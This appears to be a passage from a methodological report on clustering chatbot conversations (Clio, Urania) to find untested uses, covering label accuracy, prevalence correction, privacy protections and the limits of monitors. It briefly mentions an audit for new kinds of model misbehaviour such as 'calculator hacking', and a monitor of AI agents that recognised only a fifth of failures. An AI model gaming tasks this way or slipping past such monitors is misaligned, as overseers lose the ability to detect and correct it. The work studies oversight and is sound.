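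Clusters with many flags but low concern scores were probably false alarms. They included requests for advice on résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information, and questions about choosing a profile picture. The classifiers also flagged programming questions about security or networking, and combat statistics for characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. None of these uses is obscure, but a developer that tested its classifier only on harmful prompts would have had no reason to notice the false alarms.

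Clusters with high concern scores and few flags probably contained violations that the classifiers missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited along with the originals. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, so the unflagged shares aren't failure rates. Claude may also have refused requests that weren't flagged, and Anthropic has other classifiers that the comparison left out.

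The concern score can also fill the harm column in the ranking of untested clusters. A cluster with no test items, a high concern score and few flags should rank near the top, because neither the tests nor the classifiers have dealt with it.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer, after finding it highly reliable in separate checks. A plot of disagreements can't reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers miss, because its cluster would have a low score and few flags, just as a harmless cluster would. To keep the published plot readable, the team also omitted clusters with an average concern score below 1.75, so any wrongly flagged clusters with scores that low wouldn't appear on it. To find false alarms, they clustered the flagged conversations separately and looked for groups with low scores.

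Averages hide rare harms in another way. If 10 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 have a concern score of 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04, and the cluster looks harmless. Sorting clusters by their highest scores, or by the number of conversations that score 4 or 5, would bring it to the analyst's attention.

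## Checking that a cluster describes what users did

A language model writes each cluster's label from summaries of conversations that the analyst usually can't open, so the label may be wrong. Before a developer spends weeks on tests for "replies to eviction and debt notices", someone has to check that users asked for such replies, and roughly how often.

### Clio's accuracy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by reviewing samples of its output at each step and by running it on invented conversations whose topics they knew.

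Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged whether Clio's summary of each was accurate. Half were random Claude.ai conversations, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. The summaries were accurate for 96% of the conversations overall, 93% of the random ones and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Only 100 of the conversations were random, so the true accuracy on ordinary traffic could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

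The team then checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as placing a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

An average of 3% could come from just five or six clusters with entirely wrong contents. The reviewers also judged only whether conversations fitted their cluster, not whether the cluster was narrow enough to be useful. A reply to an eviction notice in a cluster called "Rewrite everyday letters" would count as correctly placed, although nobody could tell from the label that it involved an eviction.

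For the invented conversations, the team chose 20 ordinary topics, such as financial planning. Claude divided each topic into narrower ones, wrote opening requests in 15 languages, and extended them into 19,476 conversations. Clio summarised and clustered these without access to the topics. The team then gave Clio the 20 topics and had it assign each cluster to one. Clio put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

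On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as illegal drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and analyzing these conversations, and partly to overlap between topics.

In a separate run, Clio generated the top categories itself, as it would in a real search. The team checked the results by eye and found most of them sensible. But Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a name from which an analyst would learn very little.

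### What the tests leave open

None of these tests measured how well Clio finds a rare or unknown context. The team chose the topics in advance, and they were common. The 20 ordinary topics averaged 974 conversations each, about 5% of the set, although the paper describes only the languages as evenly distributed. A context making up one in 10,000 conversations would have appeared about twice. If Clio had misplaced both conversations, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.01 percentage points.

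The invented conversations were probably also easier to summarise than real ones. Claude wrote them and Claude models summarised them, so they may have contained few of the half-finished thoughts and pasted documents that make real chats hard to follow.

The published accuracy figures apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic says in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that it didn't validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that the figures shouldn't be cited in support of them. An analyst who finds a cluster called "Assistant gives overconfident medical answers" therefore can't assume that 97% of its conversations belong there.

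The closest thing to a test of such judgements is a comparison of Claude's concern scores with human ratings of the same 200 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means that both ranked the conversations in the same order. Half the conversations had already been flagged, so the sample contained an unusually wide range of harm. Agreement may be lower in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless and the differences in harm are small.

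### Six errors and their signs

The same appendix describes these six errors in its guidance on interpreting clusters from Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic recommends a "nothing notable" answer, screening and fixed categories. The other remedies and most of the signs follow from how the method works.

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question forces an answer for every conversation | Nearly every conversation has a "problem", often for a weak reason | Allow "nothing notable", or screen the conversations first |
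| The label overstates harm | The label is severe but a random sample of summaries is mild | Write a neutral label from random summaries |
| One topic is split over several clusters | Neighbouring labels differ mainly in wording | Combine the clusters before comparing them with the tests |
| Small topics share a cluster | The label is vague or joins unrelated activities | Cluster its conversations again on their own |
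| Each run produces different clusters | A cluster vanishes or changes size when the analysis is repeated | Keep clusters that recur, and measure prevalence with fixed categories |
| Each conversation gets only one cluster | Summaries list several requests | Divide conversations by topic, or ask about each context separately |

Anthropic illustrates forced answers with a hypothetical question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Asking what went wrong in each conversation has the same effect. If something went wrong in 2% of conversations, Claude will still report a problem in the other 98%, and the clusters will consist mostly of trivial or imaginary problems.

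Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, avoided this for some facets with a screening question. Claude described a breakdown only if it had first answered that the conversation contained one. For other facets they allowed "not applicable", which changes the set of conversations a percentage covers. Their classifier rated 12% of tasks as high-stakes but found no task to rate in 34% of conversations, so high-stakes tasks made up about 7.9% of all conversations. A separate yes-or-no question put the share at 7.8%. The close match is reassuring, although the two questions could have selected different conversations.

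Numerical scales can force answers too. Shao and colleagues changed three of their scales from 1–5 to 1–6 so that the model couldn't default to the middle value.

Labels overstate harm partly because Clio's prompts include the instruction that clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This helps safety staff find abuse but makes ordinary use look worse. Anthropic says Claude tends to name a problem, even a minor one, when asked to describe harms. Legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A label may also describe the worst conversations in a cluster instead of the typical ones. Anthropic therefore advises against using labels to estimate how common a harm is.

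When one topic is split across several clusters, the cause is usually small differences in how Claude words its summaries. Two unrelated activities may appear under one label, even if k-means had separated them, because Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release.

An "intruder" test can help to identify clusters that lump together unrelated uses. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system for finding failures in language models, had human annotators look for the one item in each cluster that didn't belong, and treated a high success rate as evidence that a cluster was coherent. An analyst could show a reader four summaries from one cluster and one from another. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a score near 20% suggests that the cluster has no clear theme. The test works best when the intruder comes from the nearest neighbouring cluster, because a request about Python would stand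 out among requests for letters even if the letters had little in common.

### How much clusters change between runs

Two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different clusters. The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two groupings are:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of items that both runs put in the same group, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the number of pairs that each run put in the same group, averaged over the two runs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

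In the earlier k-means example, one run separates the six requests into three about code and three about dreams, which puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together. If another run moves the spreadsheet formula to the dream group, its groups contain two and four requests, which puts 7 pairs together. Both runs put the same 4 pairs together. By chance they would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs, and M is 6.5, so the index is 1.2 / 3.7, or about 0.32. Moving one request has a large effect here only because there are so few pairs.

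*AgentGrad* (2026) reports this index for five runs of a language model that grouped the same short texts, which its method uses to improve AI agents' prompts. The index was 0.52 for one set of texts and 0.41 for another, so the groupings agreed well above chance but were far from identical. Conversations may give different results. As Soroka and colleagues found with insurance conversations, clusters are less stable when the same material can sensibly be grouped in several ways.

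Cluster sizes can also change between runs even if usage stays the same. If a cluster contains 1,500 conversations in one run and 2,000 in the next, the difference may be due to the second run drawing the cluster's boundaries differently.

Assigning each conversation to a single cluster causes a different error, which repeated runs won't reveal. Anthropic estimated that, as of May 2026, about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, about 10,000 would therefore have at least one topic without its own cluster assignment.

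### The WildChat trial

Reading the conversations would expose many of these errors, but privacy rules usually prevent it. Anthropic (2026) let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study Claude conversations through Clio. The researchers wrote the questions and received only clusters and counts.

Anthropic's staff spend weeks revising such questions. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tried their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the full transcripts.

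Some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic's explanation is that WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations. It doesn't say which questions failed, but a hypothetical example shows how one could. Suppose the question is how users react when the assistant changes their text. In WildChat, many of the texts might be stories, and the reactions might be matters of taste. In conversations about contracts or code, the same question could make routine corrections look like conflict. Anthropic also removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

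Another weakness is that trials can be small. For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the prompts until agreement reached 100% on the same ten conversations. But a prompt that is right only 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts. Prompts adjusted to fit those ten conversations could be less than 74% accurate on other conversations.

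The team then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured the spread of the answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the categories. Most facets scored high, including 0.75 for how critical the task was. But answers picked at random would also score close to 1, so a high score shows only that the model's answers varied, not that they were right. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their labels against Claude.ai conversations, and they expect a small number of errors.

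WildChat trials are still useful for removing badly worded questions, but passing a trial is weak evidence that a question will work on other data, especially if the deployment context is rare in WildChat.

### A checking procedure

Suppose an analyst finds a cluster called "Reply to eviction and debt notices" that contains 2% of a sample of 100,000 conversations. The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with different random seeds and different wordings of the facet question, then compare the cluster's members across runs as well as its label. If the cluster has 2,000 conversations in one run and 1,900 in another, and 1,700 appear in both, the overlap is 1,700 of 2,200 distinct conversations, or 77%. A cluster that appears with only one wording may reflect that wording more than what users did.

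At least one version of the question should allow "nothing notable" or "not stated" as an answer. If the original question asked what legal trouble the user was in, Claude may have labeled ordinary requests for budgeting advice as legal trouble. If so, the cluster should shrink sharply once the question allows those answers.

Someone then needs to read some of the conversations. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff can open transcripts for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules. A developer with similar arrangements could have an authorised employee read 30 random conversations from the cluster. If 24 of them really concern eviction or debt notices, the share in the whole cluster is probably between 63% and 90%, which is enough to confirm the context exists but not to measure how common it is.

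Outside researchers can search WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M for requests that closely match a cluster's description. If they find any, they know that people make such requests and have real wording to study. Finding none is weak evidence against the cluster, because the conversations in those public datasets come from different users.

People labelling conversations should not see the cluster name or the model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it.

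To measure prevalence, the analyst replaces the cluster with a classifier that applies the same yes-or-no question to every conversation, such as "Does the user want help replying to an eviction or debt notice they have received?" A conversation about both a tap and an eviction can then count towards both contexts. The classifier's prompt and model version have to stay the same from month to month. The analyst also needs human labels for some conversations, because even a fixed classifier makes mistakes.

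### Correcting the measured rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true rate of a context, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then the measured rate p is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

The first part comes from true cases and the second from false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

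θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the classifier flags 2% of conversations as being about eviction or debt, its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. The true rate is then (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.12%. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the classifier flags 2,000, but only about 1,124 are true cases across the whole sample. It finds about 1,011 of these, misses about 112, and wrongly flags about 989 unrelated conversations. Almost half of the flagged conversations are therefore false alarms, even though the classifier handles 99% of unrelated conversations correctly.

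For a rare context, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Small changes in the false-positive rate have a larger effect:

| False-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0% |

The analyst therefore needs many human labels of unrelated conversations. If people label 200 unrelated conversations and the classifier wrongly flags two, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. Across that range, the formula gives corrected rates from 2.1% down to below zero. With 20 mistakes in 2,000 labels, the plausible range for the corrected rate narrows to 0.5% to 1.6%.

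This problem occurs in real studies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples for estimating false positives on one film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a false-positive rate of 3/94, or 3.2%. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. To reflect the uncertainty, it recalculated each result 10,000 times with randomly resampled data and error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

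Sensitivity is hard to measure for a different reason. In the eviction example, only about one in 900 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so a person could label 1,000 of them and find one or none. Testing the classifier on known cases from the original cluster instead would probably overestimate its sensitivity, because a language model has already recognised those cases, which suggests they are easier to classify than the rest.

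A classifier that barely separates true cases from others is of little use even with a correction. If its sensitivity is 30% and its false-positive rate is 20%, the correction formula divides by their difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases.

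The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate in the labelled conversations as in the unlabelled ones. An outside researcher may be able to label only WildChat conversations. If the false-positive rate is 1% there but 2% on Claude.ai, a measured rate of 2% on Claude.ai could consist entirely of false positives, but the formula would still give a corrected rate of 1.1%. Anyone with authorised access to even a few hundred Claude.ai conversations could help check this assumption.

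No formula can recover a context that the classifier never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. If a classifier finds one true case in five and makes no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.5%. At that true rate, the classifier would flag only one conversation in a sample of 1,000 on average, so it would be fairly likely to flag none.

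## Protecting privacy and what the protections conceal

Analysts would catch many labelling errors if they could open every conversation, but developers have good reasons not to allow it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and their employers' plans. Tamkin and colleagues add that the work is repetitive, it can expose reviewers to distressing material, and no team could keep up with millions of messages a day. Reading a million conversations at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

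Clio instead has a language model read the conversations, and analysts see only what remains after four protections. It defines private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

### Clio's four protections

The first protection is an instruction to Claude to leave names, locations, all other proper nouns, phone numbers and email addresses out of its summary of each conversation. If a tenant pastes in an eviction notice, the summary should mention the notice but not the address or the landlord's name.

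The second is the aggregation threshold, the minimum numbers of users and conversations that a cluster must contain before analysts may see it. Clio checks both numbers because one person could have 200 conversations about their own lawsuit.

The third protection applies when Claude writes a name and description for the cluster. Claude again has instructions to omit private information, and because it works from summaries, it can reveal only what the first step left in them.

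The fourth is an automated audit. A model scores each finished description on this scale, and Clio removes clusters that contain private information:

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | Improve my résumé |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | Write a jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | Several thousand people | Invite my family to Springfield, Ohio |
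| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of other information | Suggest recipes for regulars at a beachside café |
| 5 | Nobody | Explain lists and sets in Python |

Scores of 3 and above count as acceptable.

These rules hide some contexts as well as people's identities. If thousands of users suddenly asked for help with one country's new benefit form, the ban on proper nouns could reduce the description of their requests to "help with government forms". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the protections may hide clusters about some public figures and organisations.

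### The measured effect

To test the protections, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations (a table elsewhere in the paper gives 25,000). It found private information (a score of 1 or 2) in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

These empirical results don't guarantee privacy, and the last one rests on few descriptions. The paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, and at that rate 5,000 conversations give about 50 clusters. Even with no leaks found in 50 descriptions, the true rate could be up to 6%. If the sample was 25,000 conversations, the limit is about 1%.

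The auditor correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. The team made the unsafe examples by inserting fictional private details into real cluster descriptions. An inserted name or address is probably easier to notice than several individually harmless details that together fit only one person. The fourth protection seems to use the same auditor that produced the measurements, so a leak the auditor can't recognise would get through that protection and be missed by the measurements.

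Several layers of protection help most when their errors are unrelated. If three steps each miss 10% of private details independently, one detail in 1,000 gets through. If all three miss the same details, such as villages' nicknames, one in ten gets through. Tamkin and colleagues list such correlated failures among the remaining risks, and every protection except the threshold relies on a language model.

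### The Imperial College audit

In 2026 Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the system's output. It gave the lab the clusters from the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies, a written threat model, two weeks, and $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more.

The threat model, which Anthropic has since updated, lists four harms:

- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude
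- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- attributing a fact to the members of a small group, such as a local congregation
- linking an organisation to something it hasn't made public, such as a planned product

The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the method works and can use any public source and the best available AI models. An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to twenty people much less concerning if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship.

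The auditors didn't reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description kept distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since it exposed no identifiable person, small group or organisation. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and try the auditors' linking method on future releases.

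These changes make discovery harder. The tools people use are part of a deployment context, so an analyst would want to see the detail that Anthropic wants to suppress.

The audit is better evidence than Anthropic's own measurements, because outsiders were trying to find a failure. But one laboratory tested one set of results for two weeks, and the threat model excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system and the security of its servers. Researchers have also published attacks on systems of this kind, including *CLIOPATRA* (2026).

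### Differential privacy

A different approach is to limit mathematically what the output can reveal about any one conversation. Suppose a report says that a cluster about bankruptcy contains 50 conversations. A second report, on the same data without your conversation, says 49. Anyone who compares them learns what you discussed. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that every possible report is almost as likely with your conversation as without it:

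Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the method that produces the report, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one conversation, and S is any set of possible reports. ε limits how much the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an observer starts out 50% sure that your conversation is in the data. The most the report can do is this:

| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Observer's highest possible certainty |
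|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 17 | 24 million | Almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and the actual leak may be far smaller.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a system built at Google and modelled on Clio. The system summarises and embeds each conversation much as Clio does. A private version of k-means then produces noisy cluster centres, and each conversation is assigned to the nearest one. The system also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum.

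A language model labels a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster with up to five keywords each, chosen from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to a language model, which writes the cluster's label. That model never receives a conversation or a summary, so the privacy guarantee holds even if it fails to follow every privacy instruction. The total ε is the sum of the ε values of the separate steps.

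### What the noise removes

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its output with that of a simplified Clio that had no formal protection. The totals below include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for the keyword list:

| Total ε | Share of topics captured | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91% | Not reported |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | About 3,300 |
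| 8 | 27% | Not reported |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 |

The strictest setting, an ε of 5, lost more than nine tenths of the topics and still gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. The losses may not be random. Between the first two private settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but the share of topics captured fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which.

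The labels also become vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected system labeled the conversation "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't among the keywords. A language model judge preferred Urania's labels in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored labels one at a time, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is poor evidence that Urania's labels are good.

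A fixed keyword list makes unanticipated contexts much harder to find. If "eviction" isn't on the list, no label can be based on it. Urania can build the list from the conversations, but only from words that enough of them share. Noise can also hide a listed word. At the strictest setting, the noise in each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, so a word chosen for five conversations may rank below one chosen for none.

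The evidence that Urania leaks less in practice than the unprotected system is weak. Liu and colleagues hid one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs, then tried to detect it from the output. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected system. Chance alone would move each score by about 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The case for Urania therefore rests mainly on the mathematical proof.

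With more data, a much stricter guarantee becomes practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini and kept the total ε at or below 0.04. After dropping clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the study still had about 800, some with labels as specific as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". The clusters averaged roughly 2,600 conversations, and noise matters less when counts are large. Random sampling also helps, because conversations outside the sample can't leak. The noise still ruled out precise comparisons of measures such as word counts.

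Their study wasn't designed to find unanticipated contexts. The team removed conversations that didn't fit any of its categories, and it kept only the clusters of recreational use that matched trends already known from the press, social media and blog posts.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than to each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, ε rises from 0.04 to 50 × 0.04 = 2, and the largest ratio rises from 1.04 to 7.4. Liu and colleagues describe user-level protection as an open problem.

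A later system replaces the clusters but keeps a fixed vocabulary. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) matches each record to a public list of units of meaning, adds noise to the totals, and lets a language model write only about the units the method selects. The summary would therefore omit any use that no unit describes.

### Small groups and small contexts

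An aggregation threshold protects small groups by hiding what they do, and unanticipated contexts often begin with small groups. Suppose 40 people in a sample ask a chatbot about the side effects of an experimental drug. If only one clinic is testing the drug, a label that mentions it could expose something about every patient there. A threshold of 100 users protects the patients, but it also keeps the developer from learning that they are asking a chatbot whether a symptom is worth reporting. Lowering the threshold to 25 would reveal this use but remove the protection. A larger sample can bring some contexts above the higher threshold, but not this one, because there are only 40 such people.

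Combinations of facets fall below the threshold sooner than single facets. Anthropic hides clusters that have too few users, and does the same for overlaps between clusters. In the earlier example, 120 of the 4,000 conversations about rewriting letters concern the loss of a home or job. If 5% of those 120 are in Tigrinya, only six conversations remain. An analyst may see that people rewrite letters, that some fear losing their homes and that some write in Tigrinya, but not that these are the same people. Formal methods have a similar gap. According to *SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania for comparison, existing work mostly releases each attribute separately.

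A developer could at least publish the share of conversations that fell into hidden clusters, so that readers know how much is missing. Publishing that share is safe only if it covers several clusters at once. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which lets readers infer that the one hidden conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this inference as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures in its threat model.

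Human reviewers removed more before the three outside groups received their results. Anthropic's staff read every cluster and redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them in each study, which accounted for 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. They shared most clusters about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around the safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from studying these methods or writing tests for them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also says that protecting privacy and the researchers' independence made the project slow and demanding to run.

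### Safety analysis without thresholds

Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without aggregation thresholds or the final audit, because its purpose is to find accounts that break the rules. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that the few staff authorised to see these results can link them to individual accounts, whereas research runs give employees no access to raw conversations.

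When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the safety team can read flagged conversations in a secure environment. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. A report that hid account details could have shown the topic but not that the accounts were working together.

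This arrangement can reveal small clusters, but mainly harmful ones. Twelve nurses who use a chatbot to translate discharge instructions break no rules, so a safety analyst has little reason to look at them, and the threshold hides them from researchers. A developer that wanted to find such contexts could let a few authorised people examine small clusters for untested uses, under the same access controls. The developer would then be reading people's conversations for a purpose other than stopping abuse, which needs a stronger justification.

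### Surveillance, consent and trust

A tool for finding patterns in private conversations can also be used for surveillance. A company, or a government putting pressure on it, could search for political opinions as easily as for spam. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such systems could be misused in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties. They reply that Anthropic restricts access, limits how long it keeps data, collects only what the analysis needs, and doesn't let Clio analyse conversations by location. They add that similar clustering tools have existed for years, so the question is whether this use of them is justified.

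Most of these safeguards are company policies, which the company can change and outsiders can't easily check. The low rates of private information don't resolve the objection, since they apply only to the research version and not the one that links results to accounts. Differential privacy wouldn't resolve it either, as Liu and colleagues say their method protects published results but doesn't address the risks of collecting the conversations in one place.

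A mistaken cluster could also lead to innocent users being punished. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

Anthropic relies for consent on its privacy policy, which permits it to analyse aggregated and anonymised interactions. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the company sampled only consumer users who had opted in to letting it use their data to improve its models. Users who accept a policy without reading it have hardly consented, and the people they write about, such as a landlord or sister, have not consented at all. Asking every user for permission would address the first problem, but the sample would then exclude everyone who refused.

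Even if the protections work, users may find the analysis invasive and lose trust in the product. Tamkin and colleagues respond that Anthropic disclosed Clio and publishes findings even when they could help competitors. They also consulted civil society organisations and made changes in response, including broader testing across languages. Users who know about the analysis can decide what to share, and those with the most to lose may keep their conversations out of the logs.

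## Finding rare contexts and estimating what remains unseen

Suppose some people who run a dialysis machine at home ask a chatbot what an alarm code means. A wrong answer could injure them, and no test covers the situation. If such requests make up one conversation in 20,000, a service with a million conversations a day receives 50 of them, but an analyst could study a large sample without learning about them. The analyst will see this context only if it appears in the sample, forms its own cluster, and passes the aggregation threshold, which hides small groups for privacy.

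### From one conversation to a visible cluster

If a context's share of use is p, a random sample of n conversations contains np of them on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

A sample of 100,000 conversations contains five dialysis conversations on average and has a 99.3% chance of including at least one, so it is easy to get this context into the sample.

Meeting the threshold requires much more data. If the threshold is 50 conversations, a sample of a million meets it only about 52% of the time, because the sample contains 50 dialysis conversations on average and the number varies by chance. Meeting it with 95% probability requires a sample of 1.24 million conversations, which contains about 62 dialysis conversations on average.

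| Conversations needed in the cluster | Sample size for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 314,000 |
| 25 | 675,000 |
| 50 | 1.24 million |
| 100 | 2.34 million |

These sizes assume that every dialysis conversation ends up in the same cluster. If a fifth of them end up in other clusters because they are worded differently, the 1.24 million becomes 1.55 million. The minimum number of users can raise it further.

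Williams and colleagues did a similar calculation for new kinds of misbehaviour. Before they looked at GPT-5.4's behaviour in use, they predicted that its ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind above a detectable rate. They assumed their audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and limited the chance of missing any of them to 5%. With about 700,000 sampled items, the detectable rate was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000.

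Their audit found nothing new, but the result depends on the assumption that ten occurrences are enough. The team's main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking. They describe that behavior as relatively common and call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. An audit for contexts would need a similar assumption, which clustering makes hard to justify.

### How k-means absorbs a small group

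In Clio's cost estimate, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters of about 100 each. Five dialysis conversations would make up only a twentieth of an average cluster. A summary such as "The user wants to know what an error code on their machine means" resembles questions about boilers and washing machines, so k-means will probably put all five in a cluster about household appliances.

Raising k slightly won't help much because, as with the elbow rule, an extra cluster usually goes to a larger group. Splitting a cluster into groups of a and b conversations, whose centres are a distance d apart, lowers the k-means total J by

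ab / (a + b) × d²

Separating five dialysis conversations from 95 appliance questions lowers J by 4.75 × d², where d is the distance between the two groups. Splitting a cluster of 400 Python questions in half lowers J by 100 × d², where d is the distance between the two halves. The dialysis conversations therefore get the extra cluster only if they are at least about 4.6 times as far from the appliance questions as the Python halves are from each other.

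A larger sample solves this only if the number of clusters grows too. With 1.24 million conversations and 1,000 clusters, the 62 dialysis conversations remain a twentieth of an average cluster. With 12,400 clusters, the average size stays at 100, and separating the 62 dialysis conversations from 38 others lowers J by 23.6 × d². The dialysis conversations then need to be only about twice as far from the others as the Python halves are from each other.

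Tamkin and colleagues say better models and prompts might reduce some of Clio's problems, including its poor grouping of rare topics. But they consider Clio fundamentally unsuited to finding rare behaviours, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations. They also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic's safety staff remove the aggregation threshold, but that doesn't help if the dialysis questions are inside a cluster about appliances.

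### A named context with no matches

An analyst may search the sample for a context they have in mind, perhaps from an incident report, and not find any cases. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common the context could still be. If its true share of conversations is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a larger share is unlikely.

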